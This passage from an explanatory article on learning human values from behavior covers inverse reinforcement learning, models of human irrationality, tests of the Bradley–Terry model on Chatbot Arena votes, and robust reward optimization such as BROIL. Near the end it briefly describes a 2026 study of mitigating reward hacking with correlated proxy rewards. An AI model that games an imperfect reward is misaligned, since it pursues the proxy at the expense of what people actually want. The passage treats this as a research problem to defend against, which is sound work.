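| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
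| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, learned with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than giving the same kind of network a fixed model. But the network was a less accurate planner than the exact calculation. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact calculation earned about ten points more than either learned planner. It also did better for all five demonstrators who had a bias but no noise, even though it didn't allow for their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance much more than adapting to biases improved it.

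That conclusion doesn't hold for every demonstrator. When the demonstrator was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise, the exact calculation earned 8.7%, while both learned planners earned about 91%. This difference is why the learned planners did better on average. An exact calculation that allowed for noise might have matched them, but the comparison didn't include one.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it used a 2019 network in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between assuming a bias and learning everything from data, and much of the later work has followed that advice. Researchers choose the general form of a limitation and learn the details from behavior. Kim and colleagues do this for limits on foresight. They also cite a 2021 method that infers a limit on each demonstrator's thinking and a 2025 method that estimates each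 demonstrator's skill.

### Why accurate predictions don't reveal values

The planner that Shah and colleagues trained with neither assumption predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact calculation predicted the fewest moves correctly but inferred the best rewards. This may be partly because several moves are often equally good, so a learner can know where someone is going without knowing which move they will make next.

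Much larger models of human choice have the same problem. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It generally predicts new participants' choices better than the specialized models psychologists had designed for those experiments. Its predictions depend on people in new situations following patterns like those in its training data, rather than on assumptions about particular biases.

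That can be enough to predict what someone will do, but Centaur's predictions don't show which choices reflect the person's values and which are mistakes. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model could predict every cigarette without identifying what the smoker values. More accurate predictions alone wouldn't identify those values, because the impossibility theorem applies even when predictions are perfect.

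Researchers can still use a predictive model to find what a hand-built model misses. In the street-crossing game, plain imitation predicted about four percentage points more of people's actions than the model with varying foresight. This suggests foresight doesn't account for all the regular patterns in their behavior. But researchers have to decide whether each remaining pattern reflects something people want or a mistake.

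### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Ordinary language models also learn something about how people choose. If they overestimate how rational people are, they may mistake errors for preferences when inferring what a user wants.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, each with two gambles. When the models reasoned step by step, they mostly predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payoff. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule and 0.61 with people's actual choices. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule.

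Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o made predictions that followed the rule less closely but also matched people's choices less well, with a correlation of 0.48. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions of what people would choose.

The researchers also tested how the models infer preferences from choices. The models ranked 47 choices between sets of candies by how strongly each one suggested that the person choosing liked a particular candy. When GPT-4o used step-by-step reasoning, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the average human ranking and 0.95 with the ranking from a learner that assumed people were rational apart from noise. The average human ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with that learner's ranking.

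People therefore seem to overestimate each other's rationality too, at least in abstract tasks like this one. A language model can agree with human judges because it makes the same mistake. This weakens the case for using human judges as the standard, as Evans and colleagues did, although their judges recognized a familiar temptation. Liu and colleagues suggest training one model to meet people's expectations and another to simulate how people really behave.

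A newer study found a similar error in a game where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the person closest to a certain fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best choice is about 33. If the others work this out too, the best choice is about 22, and so on down to 0. The Daily Star reports that researchers at the Higher School of Economics and the University of Lausanne recreated the conditions of 16 earlier experiments to test Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. They found that the models expected people to think more strategically than they do. Neither study tested models released in 2026.

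Researchers have also studied how language models themselves make choices, which matters when the models stand in for human participants. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering choose the option with the highest average payoff unless instructed otherwise. Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers, rather than more rational ones, in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

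*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that simulated participants were more rational than people on average, but this did not hold in all of its forecasting results. Four language models reacted less to new information than people did in both a stable and an unstable environment, which brought them closer to the ideal only in the stable one. On a score of how strongly forecasters reacted, the ideal in the stable environment was 0, while people scored 0.59 and the models scored between 0.15 and 0.40. In the unstable environment, the ideal was 0.94, while people scored 0.89 and the models scored between 0.26 and 0.71.

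Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. Like people, all 12 chose the expensive product more often when the context suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase. According to the psychological theory the researchers used, people do this because they care more about quality and less about price when buying a treat. The researchers could measure these two changes in ten of the models, using five kinds of context, and found both in only 26% of the combinations of model and context. A researcher who used these models as simulated shoppers could therefore correctly predict the direction of people's choices but infer the wrong reasons for them.

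## How can hidden assumptions be found and tested?

A model can predict people's choices well and still be wrong about the reasons for them, so testing its predictions exposes only some false assumptions about behavior. To deal with the others, researchers can report how much the inferred values depend on an assumption, collect other kinds of evidence, or have the machine choose actions that are acceptable under several possible sets of values.

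### What tests of prediction can catch

The usual test is to fit a model to some choices and see how well it predicts others. This works when the model rules out something people do. For example, a Boltzmann learner's model is a visibly poor fit for the guest who politely leaves the last apple.

A more specific test checks whether log-odds add up as a Bradley–Terry model requires. The log-odds of choosing A over C must equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example where they don't. A is the best of three answers and C the worst, but raters find A's advantages hard to notice. In one set of numbers that fits the example, they pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The model then predicts that they will pick A over C 92% of the time, but they do so only 60% of the time. Fitting the model anyway gives B the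 highest score, even though most raters chose the better answer in every pair.

Xing ran this test on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, which compared 32 language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds didn't fit any set of single scores. If single scores had been correct, chance would have produced about 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The misfit is real but very small. After allowing for sampling noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the 1 bit in a fair coin toss. The test doesn't identify the cause. Uneven attention could produce this pattern, and so could pooling voters who want different things.

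The test can't detect a bias that adds the same amount to an option in every comparison. If raters always favor concise answers by the same amount, the log-odds still add up. Similarly, if temptation adds 2 points to cake's apparent value against salad, soup or anything else, the diner's choices look like those of someone who just likes cake.

Xing describes each choice with the formula

log-odds = default + attention × difference in value,

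where the default is a pull toward one option that has nothing to do with its value. Whatever values and levels of attention a researcher assumes, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Assuming that there are no defaults doesn't solve the problem either. A nearly even split could mean that two answers are almost equally good, or that one is much better but few raters noticed.

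As Skalse and Abate point out, a learner built only to imitate people doesn't need to find their real preferences, so prediction is a fair test for that purpose.

### Reporting a range of values

In a sensitivity analysis, a researcher changes an assumption and checks whether the conclusion changes. The economist Charles Manski developed a more systematic approach called partial identification. The researcher chooses a set of believable assumptions, then reports every answer that fits the data under at least one of them. Stronger assumptions narrow the range of answers but make it less credible.

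For the diner who takes cake 73% of the time, the log-odds of 1 equal β × (value gap + temptation), where the value gap is the value of cake minus the value of salad. This means that

value gap = 1/β − temptation.

| Assumed temptation | Assumed β | Possible value gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | Prefers cake |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | −1 to 1 | Unknown |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1 | −1 to −0.5 | Prefers salad |
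| 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | −1.5 to 2 | Unknown |

With β at 1, the conclusion that the diner prefers cake holds only if the temptation is below 1. Someone who valued the two foods equally but felt a temptation of 1 would take cake 73% of the time. The researcher therefore has to judge whether temptation alone could raise the rate from 50% to 73%. If it could, the lunches don't show that the diner prefers cake.

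If the temptation may be anything from 0 to 2, the range never gets narrower than 2, however many lunches the researcher records. The range also doesn't show which values are most likely, so a midpoint near zero is not evidence that the diner is indifferent.

Economists test a result by asking how strong a missing variable would have to be to overturn it. Benac and colleagues describe their measure of missing information in medical records as similar.

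In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) built an algorithm that calculates such ranges for sequences of decisions. They tested it on a simulated person who values balls at 0.7, triangles at 0.2 and squares at 0.1, which lie along a road. The algorithm had to work out how much more this person would like always steering right than always steering left, and the true answer was 0.39.

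The algorithm found from six pieces of feedback that the answer could be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. It returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward function that fit the feedback could have been wrong by twice as much. The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't show which direction the person preferred. The algorithm also treats every comparison as correct, so one careless answer could exclude the person's real values from the range.

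*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the rewards that chatbot developers learn from ratings as only partially identified too.

### Collecting evidence where the doubt is

A researcher can use a range to decide what further evidence would be useful. Here they are unsure how much temptation affects the diner's choice, so they could ask the diner to order lunch a day ahead, when there is no cake in front of them. If the diner then orders cake only 27% of the time, and nothing has changed except that the temptation is gone, temptation must be worth 2 at the counter and the value gap is −1. But if half of the temptation remains a day ahead, it must be worth 4 at the counter, and the value gap is −3. The diner might also order salad in advance because they like to think of themselves as healthy, in which case the advance order could be the misleading one. The researcher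 can now estimate the strength of the temptation, but only by assuming when it is absent.

Drawing people's attention to a difference they tend to miss can be more useful than collecting more ratings. Xing proved that when attention is low, the number of ratings needed to tell which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention means about four times as many ratings are needed.

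Merker and colleagues tested targeted questions with 12 people, who compared ways for a robot to carry coffee. In some conditions, the robot discarded the evidence about features people had neglected in demonstrations, instead of using an ordinary initial estimate of what they wanted. In some, it named the neglected feature before asking its questions. Both changes significantly improved the learned rewards, and they worked even better together. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer.

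The method assumes the robot knows which feature people neglected, and in this study the researchers supplied the correct answer. It also assumes that people consider only the feature the robot names. In simulations, focusing on one feature helped at first, but the results sometimes got worse after more questions because the answers didn't show how much that feature mattered compared with the others. One participant said they preferred to balance the features themselves.

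Another approach is to give people a known goal and measure how they depart from it. A researcher could offer diners two tokens worth the same prize and see how often they take the one in front. If they do so 73% of the time, being in front has a pull of 1. To use this number in the cafeteria, the researcher must assume that position affects choices of real food as strongly as choices of tokens. Planners trained on tasks with known rewards rely on a similar assumption.

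Researchers can also ask people which of their choices they endorse. A diner might go through last week's lunches and mark the ones they would choose again. This would provide the labels that Gorman and Armstrong say a value learner needs, but only if the diner is honest and knows what they want. The researcher also has to decide when to ask, since the diner may endorse different lunches when ordering and when looking in the mirror.

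People may answer differently if they know what their answers are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their responses would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it norms they thought it should have. Such answers may be a better guide to what people think is right than to what they want for themselves.

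### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Unlike most researchers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the model. They used a delivery game like the one in Knox and colleagues' earlier study, and encouraged people to judge clips by either summed reward or regret.

They tried three interventions. In the first, they displayed each clip's summed reward or regret without telling people to use it. This is possible only when the researcher already knows the rewards. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these numbers and had them practice using it. In the third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to use summed reward, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage people to use regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

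| Intervention | Intended model | Did answers fit the model better? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
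| Changing the question | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | No significant change | Yes |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had nine or ten. Following a model more closely didn't guarantee better learned rewards. People trained to use summed reward followed that model closely, but their answers led to worse learned rewards than untrained people's answers did. The researchers attribute this to identifiability problems with the summed-reward model.

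The effect of a question can also be hard to predict. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers asked people which path they would "prefer to start with". They wanted people to consider how well each clip turned out, including where the vehicle ended up, but the question produced a significant shift toward judging the quality of the decisions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their approach changes how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is a reasonable description of the game, because the researchers assigned the point values. Most of the interventions helped the learner recover those values, so it is fair to say they corrected the data. But the experiments can't show what the same training would do when people judge by their own values.

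Suppose a researcher told the polite dinner guest to consider only how much they would enjoy an apple. The guest's answers would then fit the Boltzmann model much better, and a machine that learned from them would take the last apple. The guest would still have good manners, but the researcher would have removed them from the data. A better fit therefore can't show whether such training corrects people's answers or shapes them to fit the theory. That depends on whether the model leaves out anything the person cares about.

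Changing the model may sometimes be easier than training people to fit it. After people moved to the new game, the regret model fitted the answers of people with no special training better than the summed-reward model fitted the answers of people trained to use summed reward.

### Acting cautiously under several reward functions

If the evidence still allows several sets of values, a machine can choose an action that limits the possible loss under all of them. Suppose a diner might value cake up to 1 point more or up to 1 point less than salad, and a mixed plate is worth the average of its parts. Serving only cake or only salad could leave the diner 1 point worse off than the best choice, while serving half a portion of each would leave them at most 0.5 points worse off.

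Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, developed an algorithm called BROIL for longer tasks. It starts with a sample of reward functions that could explain the demonstrations, then looks for the policy with the highest value of

λ × average return + (1 − λ) × average return under the worst few reward functions,

where the return is the total discounted reward, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.

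Suppose a robot can take a shortcut across a lawn. Under nine out of ten candidate reward functions, the shortcut is worth 1 more than going around, and under the tenth it is worth 6 less, so on average it is worth 0.3 more. If the algorithm gives weight λ to the average and 1 − λ to the worst tenth of the candidates, the shortcut scores 0.3 × λ − 6 × (1 − λ), and the robot takes it only if λ is above about 0.95.

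Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory machine that ages through four stages. At each stage, the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is usually cheap but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially for an old machine. The researchers sampled 2,000 possible sets of costs. With λ at 1, the algorithm never replaced parts. With λ at 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Settings in between greatly improved the worst outcomes while lowering average performance only slightly.

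In the other test, the algorithm saw one demonstration that stayed on white squares and avoided red ones. From some starting points, the quickest route crossed a red square, and the demonstration didn't show how bad that would be. One version of BROIL, which compared its policy with the demonstration, avoided red squares when λ was low and took the shortcut when λ was high. It achieved better average and worst-case results than both a standard IRL method and one that planned only for the worst case. Brown and colleagues note that planning only for the worst case can produce absurd behavior, such as a self-driving car that never joins a busy highway.

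*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movements and environments whose dynamics the learner doesn't know. It reports significantly better performance than other leading methods when a few demonstrations leave the reward very uncertain.

In the test with red squares, Brown and colleagues scored policies on the same sample of reward functions that BROIL used for planning. The test therefore shows that the algorithm balances risk as intended, but not that the sample includes what a real person wants. The sample also depended on a Boltzmann model with β at 10. The most cautious policy departed from one of the demonstrator's actions at this setting, but matched all of them when β was much higher.

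### Who chooses the range?

Caution helps only if at least one of the learner's guesses about what a person wants is close to the truth. If the learner assumes that people are never tempted, all of its guesses will favor cake once it has seen the person choose cake at enough lunches, and it will serve cake no matter how cautious it is.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) considered a much wider set of possibilities. They started with an imperfect reward function and a policy they trusted. Their algorithm planned for the worst reward function that had a given correlation with the imperfect one on that policy's behavior. In tests that included traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, the algorithm had better worst-case results than an earlier method that mainly keeps the machine's behavior close to the trusted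 policy.

But the researchers had to choose the correlation, and they say there is no principled way to find the best value. They tried several for each task and settled on values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin treatment. They also tested a version that considered only rewards built from a list of known features. It had the best worst-case results when the list was right, but its results got worse when the test used features that weren't on the list.

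The diner's lunch depends on the same choice. If the researcher allows a temptation of up to 0.8, cake is better throughout the range. If the limit is 2, the safest plate is half cake, and if it is 4, the safest plate is only a quarter cake. With no limit in either direction, every value gap fits the lunches, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. The researcher therefore has to set a limit that can't be determined from the lunches.

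Researchers can at least report the point where the conclusion changes, which for this diner is a temptation value of 1. Readers who disagree about how tempting cake is can then draw their own conclusions. But this tests only the assumptions the researcher thought to question. If the diner often takes cake because the salad has run out, trying different values for temptation won't reveal that.
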